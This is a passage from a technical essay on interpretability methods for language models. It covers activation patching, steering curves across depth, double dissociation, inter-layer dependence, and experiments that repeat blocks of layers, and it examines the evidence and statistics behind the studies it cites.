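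Arithmetic prompts vary in this way. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that the answers to small subtractions emerge as early as layers 25 to 30, and the answers to large ones around layers 35 to 38. It also reports that attention made the first number in the problem the top prediction at the last token in 43% of cases, at layer 26.3 on average, and the second number in 32%, at layer 19.6 on average. In 66% of cases one number appeared without the other, so the averages don't show that the model fetches one number and later the other. Even among 1,000 sums of three-digit numbers, *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found that the right answer first became the top prediction anywhere from layer 23 to layer 31 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These are logit-lens readings, but an ablation curve for the same prompts would probably average over similar differences.

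### Patching between the humps

When individual prompts do have two humps, patching in the valley between them can show what the model has computed by that point. Suppose the humps are at layers 8 and 22 and the prompt is "The capital of the country with the Colosseum is". The experimenter runs the model on "The language of the country with the Louvre is" and copies the landmark token's residual stream at layer 15 into the run on the first prompt.

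If the model answers "French", it had already worked out that answer by layer 15, and layer 22 only reads the result. If it answers "Paris", the copied vector identified France or the Louvre, and the model still had to find the capital. Since skipping layer 8 also does harm on this prompt, "Paris" would be evidence for two operations. If the answer remains "Rome", later layers no longer use the landmark's position, so the experimenter should repeat the test at other tokens.

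The prompts have to differ in both the landmark and the request. If both prompts asked for a capital, the model would output "Paris" whether the patch transferred the country or the finished answer.

### Why a test for two peaks is weak

Statistical tests for bimodality, such as the dip test, estimate how easily a distribution with one peak could have produced a sample of independent observations. A layer-sensitivity curve is a set of a few dozen heights at fixed positions, not a sample of this kind. Treating the heights as counts makes the result depend on the units, because multiplying every height by ten would make the supposed sample ten times larger and a shallow valley far more significant.

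The heights also depend on one another, because neighbouring layers receive nearly the same residual stream. If each layer's value has a correlation of 0.8 with the next, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, 32 layers estimate the curve's average height only as precisely as 32 × (1 − 0.8) / (1 + 0.8), or about 3.6, independent values would. Smoothing still leaves accidental humps. A five-layer moving average of 32 random values produces 28 values, and on average 6.5 of them are higher than both neighbours.

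A better test treats the prompts as the sample. The experimenter chooses three layers in advance, say 8, 15 and 22, and then tests new prompts. For each one, they take the lower of the values at layers 8 and 22 and subtract the value at layer 15. The result is 0 for every prompt in the mixture above and 1.9 for every prompt in the uniform model. Noise tends to reduce the lower of two values, so this test will sometimes miss real pairs of humps.

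Comparing two curves needs similar care, because their peaks can be far apart by chance. Wang and colleagues decided beforehand to call a model's probing and steering curves dissociated if their correlation was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. All three models met the distance criterion, with peaks 7, 10 and 9 layers apart. But two peaks placed at random among 28 layers are at least five apart 70% of the time, and three models of these sizes would all meet the criterion by chance about 40% of the time.

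### Double dissociation

Opposite patterns of damage give neuropsychologists a stronger argument for separate functions. If damage to one brain area impairs speech but not comprehension, comprehension might just be the easier task. But if damage to another area impairs comprehension and not speech, a difference in difficulty can't explain both results. Broca's and Wernicke's areas are the classic example. Hans-Lukas Teuber named this pattern double dissociation in 1955, and Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, still call it the gold standard for establishing modularity.

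The standard objection is that one interconnected system can produce the same pattern. Suppose two tasks depend on the strength of one signal, which is normally 5. Task X works if the strength is at least 4, and task Y works if it is at most 6. Layer A adds 2 to the signal and layer B subtracts 2. Skipping A leaves 3, so only X fails, and skipping B leaves 7, so only Y fails. The dissociation is perfect even though neither layer is specialized for either task.

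Plaut (1995) made the objection in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, using a trained network that mapped written words to meanings. Damage to one pathway mostly impaired abstract words and damage to another mostly impaired concrete ones, though the network had no separate part for either kind of word. Random damage to either pathway could also produce either deficit. The two pathways did function differently, so the double dissociation correctly indicated a difference between them, but it was misleading about what that difference was.

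The training data can reverse a dissociation. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, replicated a model of how people name objects. In that model, adding noise to the weights impaired the naming of animals more than the naming of artefacts, while cutting connections impaired both. When they trained the network on an earlier set of items, cutting connections impaired the naming of artefacts more.

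Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot, in general, reliably reveal cognitive structure, and that each case needs other evidence. Davies gives a more useful account in *Double Dissociation*, on which separate modules may be the best explanation of a double dissociation even when others are possible. Some data patterns also rule out more rival explanations than others. Kadlec and van Rooij recommend looking for a reversed association, in which two measures rise and fall together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. No single quantity can produce this pattern if each measure only rises, or only falls, as the quantity grows, so the signal in the example above could not produce it.

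*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports a double dissociation inside transformers too. Suppressing one set of directions in the residual stream raised the loss on a model's major tasks by 211%, but on minor and unfamiliar tasks by only about 12%. In the middle layers, suppressing directions orthogonal to these harmed the minor and unfamiliar tasks more than the major ones. In the final layers it harmed all the tasks, so a double dissociation can depend on depth.

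Two functions may be separable even if there is no double dissociation between layers. Saha and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on 11 tasks and compared two that have no computation in common. In one type of network, ablating selected neurons scored 0.00 on an index that rises with selective damage and falls with side effects, while ablating learned combinations of neurons scored 0.47. Two functions could likewise share all of a transformer's layers and still occupy different directions in the residual stream.

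### Steering the input and steering the output

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, infer two phases of computation from a pair of crossing curves. They used prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is", a task from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Twelve starting months and twelve intervals make 144 prompts. The month with the highest logit was the correct answer on 95% of them for Llama 3.1 8B, 85% for Mistral 7B and 70% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

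They steered each model in two ways, one layer at a time. The input vector from January to February is the average activation at the starting-month token when that month is February, minus the average when it is January. They added it at that token, and made similar vectors for the interval. The output vector comes from the last token of the prompt. It is the average activation there over prompts for which the model predicts one month, minus the average over prompts for which it predicts another, and they added it only at the last token. Both kinds of steering have the same measure of success:

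C = (new answer's logit − old answer's logit after steering) − (the same difference before steering)

If May leads June by 6 before steering and June leads May by 2 afterwards, C is 2 − (−6) = 8.

In all three models, input steering had its main effect over roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and output steering over the last third. Steering the interval had the same early effect as steering the month, so the result doesn't depend on the input and the answer both being months. The pattern recurred for days of the week, with 49 prompts, and for hours on a clock, with 144. Haim and McNamee placed the transition at the intermediate layer where the output curve and the interval curve were closest. A second method placed it where smoothed curves crossed, and the resulting depths agreed across tasks to within 2.5% of the network's depth, which is less than one layer.

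All three tasks are additions that wrap around, in nearly identical sentences, so their agreement is good evidence that the transition is stable for this kind of prompt but little evidence about others. The crossing point also depends on how strong each vector is. If the input effect falls steadily from 8 to 0 between layers 16 and 24 while the output effect rises from 0 to 8, the curves cross at layer 20. Doubling the output effect moves the crossing to layer 18.7.

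### What the crossing dates

Haim and McNamee conclude that early layers process context and later ones form the prediction, which they call a "functional dissociation across depth". This is not a double dissociation in the neuropsychologists' sense, which requires two functions that can fail separately. They used one task and one measure of success, and they intervened at different token positions, so the curves could cross because information moves from the input tokens to the last token. This happened in the toy model of a single transfer, where patching the landmark stopped having an effect at the same depth where patching the last token began to have one.

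The interval curve depends almost entirely on this transfer. Every prompt has the same text before the interval, so if the interval is a single token, its activation at a given layer is identical in all twelve prompts that contain it. Adding the steering vector therefore turns the activation for "Four" into exactly the activation for "Five", so the experiment is ordinary activation patching. The curve must fall once later layers stop reading from that position, whatever operation comes next.

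The output curve is better evidence of an operation, because of how Haim and McNamee built the vector. Each answer month arises from twelve prompts, which include every starting month once and every interval once. Suppose the last token held only separate copies of the month and the interval, added together. Its average activation would then be the same for every answer, and the output vector would be zero. Output steering can therefore work only once the last token holds something that depends on the combination, such as the answer. (They grouped prompts by the model's own predictions, so errors upset the balance, most of all in Qwen.)

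The model could instead have done the addition at the month's token, since the starting month follows the interval, and attention could then have copied the result to the last token. The month vector averages over all twelve intervals, so steering with it would stop working once the addition was done, even before the copying. If the copying happened many layers later, neither kind of steering would work in the layers between. Haim and McNamee describe one effect starting roughly where the other ends, which fits addition at the last token better, though a gap of a few layers would be easy to miss.

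Separate experiments locate the layers where the transfer happens. Engels and colleagues found that attention copies the starting month to the last token in layers 15 to 17 of 32-layer models, which they said is why interventions on the month stop working there. In Llama 3 8B, the three attention heads with the largest effects on the months task were in layers 15, 16 and 18. Adding the answer to the month and the interval did not help explain these heads' outputs, so the heads evidently carry the month and the interval rather than the answer.

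Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, located the transfer in the same model by restricting attention. For sums of three numbers, they replaced each token's activation after the first 15 layers with its average over other sums containing that token. They then let the last token attend to the numbers only in layers 15 and 16. The model still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums it had originally got right. Two of the heads that carried the numbers, in layers 15 and 16, were the same ones that Engels and colleagues found on the months task. The logit lens did not show the answer clearly until about layer 24, about eight layers after the transfer. But the restricted model failed almost completely on word problems, so these layer numbers apply only to simple arithmetic prompts.

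### A gradual change in geometry

Haim and McNamee avoid the change of position in their geometric measurements by following one token through all the layers. They used sets of 1,000 text sequences, short or long, in normal or shuffled word order. From each sequence they took either the final full stop or the fourth token from the end, which varies between sequences.

They first used the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², to measure how many directions the activations spread over. Each λ is the variance in one direction, so ten equal variances give a ratio of 10 and a single nonzero variance gives 1. For full stops, the ratio rose and fell in the early layers and then settled. For the varied tokens, its profile was broader and often had several peaks. Untrained models had different profiles, so the architecture alone does not explain the trained models' profiles.

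They then tested whether tokens whose activations point in similar directions also lead to similar predictions. For full stops, this correlation grew gradually with depth. For the varied tokens in normal text, it was absent in the early layers and became positive in the late phase. There was no consistent relation in shuffled text.

These results extend the finding beyond calendar prompts and show activations becoming more closely tied to predictions at a fixed position. They are not evidence for two stages over spread-out computation. The direction of the final activation determines the prediction, and the residual stream approaches that activation as layers add to it, so a network whose layers all contributed equally should also show a gradual rise.

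Haim and McNamee also steered the months task by changing only the direction of an activation or only its length. Changing the direction at the last token worked in the late phase, but changing the length had almost no effect at any depth. The result for length is partly inevitable, because these models normalise the residual stream before the unembedding, which removes its overall length.

Changing direction at the input tokens had almost no effect, even in early layers. Yet at the interval token, this edit gives the activation exactly the same direction as successful input steering does, and only the length differs. Changing length hardly mattered either, so the direction edit should have had an effect similar to that of input steering. Until someone explains why it didn't, this result is poor evidence that direction matters only in late layers.

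### Swapping the ingredients at the last token

An experimenter can distinguish a change of operation from a change of position by staying at the last token and swapping the starting month, the interval and the answer one at a time. Feucht and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B, one of Haim and McNamee's three models, using slightly different prompt wording. For each variable, they used training to look for a small set of directions in the residual stream where a swap would change only that variable, then tested the set on new pairs of prompts.

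Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month gave the expected new answer in 93.4% of tests, and swapping the interval did so in 97.5%. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping the answer worked in 85.2% of tests. The token position was the same throughout, so information moving between positions cannot explain the change, and in this model the MLP combines the month and the interval.

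In that step, layer 18 seems to compute an ordinary sum, which later layers convert into a month. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant directions from "6+8=" into a months prompt, the model tended to answer "February", the 14th month if January is the first. At the last token, the circular arrangement in which the model represents months did not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25. So the layers that Haim and McNamee group together as forming the prediction include at least one further operation after the addition.

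Running the same swaps in Mistral and Qwen would show whether their crossings also mark an addition at the last token. If they do, there should be layers where the month and the interval can be swapped separately at that token, followed by layers where only the answer can be swapped. If only the answer can be swapped there at any layer, the model did the addition at an earlier position, and the crossing marks the layer where the answer reaches the last token.

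## Experiments that go beyond the single-layer curve

Several recent experiments address questions that a single-layer curve leaves open. They measure pairs of layers, change several layers at once, move information between prompts, or run a whole block twice.

### Which layers depend on which

Csordás and colleagues measured the dependence between pairs of layers in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They ran each prompt normally and then again with one layer, s, skipped. In both runs they recorded what every later layer l added to the residual stream. If c(l) is that contribution in the normal run and c′(l) is the contribution when layer s is missing, the dependence of layer l on layer s is

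D(s, l) = ‖c′(l) − c(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. If layer 20 normally adds a vector of length 10, and skipping layer 12 changes it by a vector of length 4, then D(12, 20) is 0.4. Csordás and colleagues kept the largest value over all tokens and prompts, so a high entry in their matrix may come from a single token. Low entries are more informative because they mean that no token in the ten prompts showed a strong dependence.

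Layers in the second half of the network had little influence on later layers, but skipping one changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping an earlier layer. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers make important but mostly independent adjustments to the next-token prediction. When they skipped a layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effect only on later tokens, layers in the second half had almost no effect. This drop is the abrupt step described at the start.

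Other measurements change at about the same depth. Halfway through the network, each layer's contribution becomes much smaller relative to the residual stream. Most layers in the first half partly cancel what the stream already contains, while those in the second half mostly strengthen it. Logit lens predictions also begin to agree with the final prediction around the midpoint. But these measurements are not fully independent. A layer that writes little relative to the stream hardly changes the input of later layers, so its weak influence may result from its small contribution.

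Layers also aren't "mostly independent" on every task. Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic, layer 18 of 32 computes a sum that later layers turn into a month. So at least some layers in the second half of that model build on each other's results.

### A test for blocks

A matrix of dependences between layers can show whether a network is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. Suppose a six-layer network has blocks in layers 0 to 2 and 3 to 5, with a mean dependence of 0.6 within blocks and 0.1 between them. The ratio of within-block to between-block dependence is 6. If the same total were spread evenly, every pair of layers would have a dependence of 0.3 and the ratio would be 1.

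A ratio above 1 is not enough to show that layers form blocks, because neighbouring layers may just affect each other more than distant ones. In the third network in the table, the dependence between neighbours is 0.6 and halves with each extra layer of distance. In the fourth, layers 0 to 2 affect every later layer by 0.5, and layers 3 to 5 affect later layers by 0.1.

| Network | Mean within blocks | Mean between blocks | Ratio | Ratio with the boundary one layer earlier |
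|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Same dependence everywhere | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dependence fades with distance | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Only early layers matter to others | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Moving the boundary distinguishes two real blocks from influence that fades with distance, because the ratio drops sharply in the first case but hardly changes in the second. An experimenter should also choose the boundary on some prompts and calculate the ratio on others, since the best of many boundaries will look good by chance.

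The fourth network is the closest to what Csordás and colleagues describe in Llama. It changes abruptly in the middle, but the ratio is below 1 because the late layers depend more on the early ones than on each other. A network can therefore change sharply halfway through even if its second half behaves more like a sum of separate contributions than like a block.

Skipping a layer is also the wrong intervention for this test, which needs to measure direct dependence, excluding effects passed on through the layers in between. If two blocks communicate through a single link, skipping layer 0 can spoil the result that the first block passes on and so change every layer in the second, making the two blocks look tightly connected. Csordás and colleagues also measured direct dependence and found scattered pairs of strongly dependent layers, not necessarily close together. This pattern may reveal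 a mechanism that spans several layers, but it gives little support to contiguous blocks.

### Harder problems and deeper models

If a model solves a problem in successive steps, a problem with more steps should make more use of later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance e(l) for later tokens:

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

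The experiments used competition problems from the MATH dataset, which come with difficulty levels, and questions from MQuAKE, which require a known number of factual steps. With 20 examples at each level, the score stayed flat as problems became harder or needed more steps.

This is evidence against a simple scheme in which each further step occupies a later band of layers, but it is weaker evidence against stages in general. Equal importance at layers 20 and 40 gives the same score as importance concentrated at layer 30, so the score would miss a computation that spread to both earlier and later layers. A model can also handle a harder problem by writing out more of its working, without using more layers for each token. The architecture does not force the result, since small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps.

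They also asked whether a deeper model does new kinds of computation. For every pairing of a layer in Qwen 2.5 1.5B with a layer in Qwen 2.5 14B, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, such as the midpoints of the two models. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers.

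That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not favour spread-out computation over stages. If the small model had four stages of seven layers each and the large one had the same four stages with twelve layers each, layers at equal relative depths would still match best. Two models that both move gradually from the current token to a prediction of the next would also produce the diagonal pattern, because they start and end at the same points.

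### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model processes its prompt, then generates an answer one token at a time. During generation, attention can retrieve information that the layers stored at the prompt's tokens. A layer may therefore matter because of what it stored while processing the prompt, what it does during generation, or both.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, mainly using Qwen3-8B-Base and ten GSM8K questions. They skipped each layer first throughout the run, then only while the model processed the prompt, measuring the disturbance during generation in the second case. They also measured direct dependence, once at all positions and once only at generated tokens. Intervening on middle layers tended to cause the largest disturbances in all four cases. The prompt-only result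 shows that some of these layers' influence on generation comes through what they computed at the prompt's tokens.

The design never skips a layer during generation alone. Suppose skipping it throughout causes a disturbance of 0.5 and skipping it only during reading causes 0.4. Skipping it only during generation could cause 0.1, if the two effects add up, or 0.4, if skipping the layer in either phase is enough to cause most of the disturbance. Subtracting one measurement from the other can't distinguish these cases. The direct measurements at generated tokens help, but they leave out effects that pass through intermediate layers.

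Zhang and colleagues interpret the middle layers as a stage that turns particular words into abstract relations. Their evidence comes from classifiers trained to recognise patterns such as ABBA in sequences like "cat dog dog cat" and tested on sequences like "oil pig pig oil". The classifiers transferred best when they used what the middle layers had written. This suggests a more specific operation than a curve could, but it doesn't show that the model uses the pattern. The importance of the middle layers fits poorly with Abbes and colleagues' layer-skipping curve for Qwen3-8B, which spikes at layer 0. The two results may both be right, because disturbance to later layers and damage to predictions are different measures.

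The head-level experiment has a related weakness. In Gemma3-12B-IT, removing the attention heads that scored highest on a measure of how they combine information reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did. The high-scoring heads were concentrated in the middle layers, so the result may reflect their depth instead of what they do. Removing random heads from the same layers would be a stricter control.

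### Several layers at once

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, found that copying instruction information at two layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of copying it at each layer alone. They used OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. In one run, the model received an instruction, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym", followed by an adjective. In a second run, a meaningless filler token replaced the instruction. They copied the residual stream from the instruction's last token into the filler's position, at one layer or at two, and measured how far the right answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. They call the copied activations instruction vectors.

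A second copy helps, even though the first stays in the residual stream, because the filler has no instruction before it. After a copy at layer 3, the following layers process that position without the text they would normally read, so by layer 7 its vector differs from the original. A second copy at layer 7 corrects the vector, so later tokens can read a suitable version of the instruction both before and after layer 7.

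The choice of measure can produce an excess without any interaction between the layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues used the reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top answer, 0.1 for the tenth and 0.01 for the hundredth. Suppose the right answer starts in 100th place and each copy makes its rank ten times better. Either copy alone raises the score from 0.01 to 0.10, a gain of 0.09. Both together bring the answer to first place, a gain of 0.99, which is 5.5 times the sum of the separate gains. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also reported an excess in logits, which does not have this problem.

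The statistical support is weaker than it looks. For each task, they tested whether the joint effect in the ten best configurations was greater than or equal to the sum of the separate effects, so a tie counted as a success. Ties seem to have been common. On the antonym task, copying at layers 0 and 15 raised the 1-billion-parameter model's average score by 0.13, exactly as much as copying at layer 0 alone, and copying at layer 3 alone did as well as the best pairs. The near-zero p-values also seem to come from comparing scores of 0 and 1 with 50 instead of 0.5. If so, the published t-value for layers 3 and 7, on questions about which animals can fly, means that the inequality held in about 62% of samples. That pair was also chosen from 136 configurations for its performance on the same data, which further weakens the evidence.

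The meaning of even a reliable excess depends on whether the experimenter restores or removes layers. The table shows two simple relations between layers A and B, with a full effect of 3.0 points.

| Relation | Restore A | Restore B | Restore both | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers needed | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Either layer enough | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

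An excess suggests that both layers are needed if the experiment restores them, and that either is enough if it removes them. The instruction-vector experiment restores information, so an excess there suggests that later computation needs something from each layer, or needs more of the same thing than one layer supplies. In both cases, a single-layer curve would understate the layers' importance. But the excess does not show that layers 3 and 7 form a stage, because they are not neighbours and the experiment did not establish that the layers between them carry out one operation.

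### An intervention that predicts the answer

The best evidence for what a layer's information does comes from an intervention whose result the experimenter can specify in advance. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2025), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, examines tasks in which a model answers a request by finding something in a text. Variengien and Winsor built 15 datasets, from questions about stories to problems about computer code, and tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters.

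Suppose one prompt contains a story about Anna in Lima and asks for the city, while a second contains a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name. The experimenters copied the last token's residual stream from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. In this example, Pythia-2.8b's results on the story questions would be as follows.

| Layer of the copy | Model's answer | What the answer combines |
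|---|---|---|
| Before layer 13 | Bob | Second request, second story |
| Layers 15 to 16 | Paris | First request, second story |
| After layer 27 | Lima | First request, first story |

The output "Paris", which is the right answer to neither prompt, supports the view that by layers 15 to 16 the last token holds the request in a form that later layers can apply to a different story. General damage would be unlikely to produce "Paris". If the copied vector already held the answer to the first prompt, the model would output "Lima". If those layers only kept the residual stream in a range that later layers can handle, a healthy vector from any prompt would work, and the model would still output "Bob". A layer-sensitivity curve could show only that changing those layers affects the output.

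The result also held across most of the models and tasks tested. Variengien and Winsor included only the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was at least 70% accurate to begin with. In 98 of them, copying at the best layer gave the expected mixed answer at least 70% of its normal probability. They chose that layer after seeing the results, so its exact number could partly reflect noise, but choosing the best of several dozen layers is unlikely to produce such a high probability for one specific answer. Copying worked even when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the vector seems to represent the content of the question rather than the layout of the prompt.

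Because the two stories differ, the experiment can tell a moved request from a moved answer, which the paired prompts of Pola and Balasubramanian could not. But it doesn't show that the middle layers work out the request. The mixed answer appears suddenly between layers 14 and 15 in Pythia-2.8b, and Variengien and Winsor think the model had probably already processed much of the question at earlier tokens, and attention then carried the result to the last token. The sudden change shows when that result arrives. The gap between layers 16 and 27 gives a rough range for the retrieval from the story, but many of those layers might do other things.

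The division is also less clear at the level of individual components. Some attention heads in Pythia-2.8b helped retrieve the city only when it had a particular name, such as Cusco, so different heads evidently do the same job for different cities. The function can still be stable at the level of layers. Bechtel and Richardson allow for this kind of division, but a search for one fixed set of heads would miss it.

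The request vector can be used to counter distracting text. Variengien and Winsor added a distractor that cut Pythia-12b's accuracy to 15.5%, then raised it to 97.5% by copying in the request vector from a single trusted prompt. On a different distractor, the same method raised the accuracy of the much smaller Pythia-410m from 0% to 70.5%. The prompts were simple and always asked for a city, but the intervention had the effect we would expect if the vector plays its proposed role.

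### Running a block of layers twice

In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, Ng (2026) tries to find functional blocks by repeating them. One resulting model, which runs a block of seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B twice with no change to the weights, reached the top of a public ranking of open models in 2024. Ng selected the block using small tests of arithmetic and emotional understanding rather than the ranking's own benchmarks, so the ranking was a fair check on the choice.

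*How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, a 2026 forum post by Ng (username dnhkng), reports that repeating one layer did nothing, repeating too many did harm, and only repeating blocks of about seven layers helped. From this, Ng draws the strong conclusion that training creates circuits that work only as complete units. The post also reports that every benchmark improved, but *RYS XLarge*, the description published with the model, lists a 2.05% fall in instruction following. The average rose by 2.61%, helped by a 17.72% gain on a test of multi-step reasoning about stories.

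A later experiment by the same author undermines the claim about block size. Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, repeated every possible block in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B and retested the best candidates on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 social scenarios. These were the best results for their cost:

| Layers repeated | Extra layers | Gain in arithmetic | Gain in emotional understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
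| 33 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.095 |
| 31 to 33 | 3 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| 30 to 34 | 5 | 0.028 | 0.098 |
| 26 to 33 | 8 | 0.028 | 0.101 |

Repeating layer 33 alone gives 87% of the combined gain from repeating the eight-layer block. A circuit that worked only when complete should gain little from repeating one of its layers, yet Ng reads the table as evidence for a small core circuit in layers 30 to 34. The original search also used only 16 questions of each kind. On that small test, repeating a single layer never raised the emotional score by more than 0.013, but on the larger test, repeating layer 33 raised it by 0.095. The small test could easily have missed useful single layers in the first model too.

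The rival explanation is refinement, in which the middle layers make small and largely interchangeable improvements to the same representation, so a second pass adds more of them. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) makes the related point that the redundancy that makes a middle layer safe to delete also makes it safe to repeat. Under refinement, gains should change gradually with the size and position of the repeated block, whereas a discrete circuit should produce a jump when the block contains the whole circuit and a loss when the block's boundaries move. The results for Qwen3.5-27B look more like refinement, at least for block size.

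Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) tested refinement in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* and got mixed results. In Gemma 2 2B, running any block three times reduced accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, which is a problem for both accounts. Averaging the repeated result with the normal one raised accuracy from 68.75% to 69.53% for the best block, layers 10 to 13, but the standard error was 1.3 points and they had picked the block on the same benchmark. Random noise of matching size did slightly worse than real repetition, but most of these differences were also small compared with the errors.

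Researchers who tried to repeat Ng's finding disagree about where the useful layers are. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, followed the original procedure most closely. They repeated and skipped every contiguous block of layers in Qwen3-8B and tested the model on questions from six academic subjects. Repeating layers 18 to 22 helped most. Repeating or skipping blocks that crossed a boundary at layer 6 ruined accuracy, and the layers' provisional predictions changed sharply at the same place. This is the best evidence in these experiments for a real boundary, though Westerhoff and colleagues call it correlational and it covers only one model and one benchmark.

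Such a boundary may mark a change in representation format rather than the start or end of an operation. A repeated block sends its output back to its own first layer, which will work properly only if that output resembles its usual input. Ng gives much the same explanation for why middle blocks tolerate repetition. This explanation requires the layers to use compatible representations, but not to complete any particular operation together.

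In other experiments, the best layers to repeat were near the input. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar, 2025), duplicating the first attention layers often gave better results. *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) reports that repeating three early layers of Mistral-7B raised its score on a reasoning test from 29.4% to 70.6%, while repeating five lowered it by 5.9 points. Panuganti takes this as a sign of sharp boundaries. But all the scores are multiples of one seventeenth, so the test probably had 17 questions, and the 5.9-point loss was a single question. On a broader set of 250 questions, the repeated block lowered Mistral's score by 5.6 points, while models with up to 3 billion parameters gained between 0.4 and 10.0 points.

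*From Growing to Looping* (2026) repeated a block of layers and then trained the models further. Of the six four-layer blocks it compared, the best one to repeat was usually in the middle, at layers 8 to 11 or 12 to 15. This doesn't establish what those layers did before the further training, because they could have adapted during it.

A larger controlled test found little benefit from repeating layers in a model of ordinary size. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) added nine repeated layers to Qwen3-8B without training. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K (p = 0.06) and from 76.0% to 76.6% on 500 harder problems (p = 0.74). They also trained models with and without a repeated block on the same data. The block raised the score of a model with 0.8 billion parameters from 44.2% to 48.3%, but did not help models with 4 or 9 billion.

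The small model's gain came only partly from better reasoning. Many of its answers hit the length limit, and forcing the unrepeated model to finish raised its score to about 54%. When both versions were forced to finish, the repeated one still led by 2.5 points with the same amount of compute. Westerhoff and colleagues found a similar problem when they reproduced a system that chooses which layers to skip or repeat for each question. In the original setup, the system's gain came entirely from fixing the format of answers.

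Running a block twice also increases how much it writes to the residual stream, and that alone could improve performance. An experimenter could check this by running the block once and multiplying its contribution by a constant. If scaling helped as much, the gain from the second pass would not be evidence that the block had carried out an operation twice.
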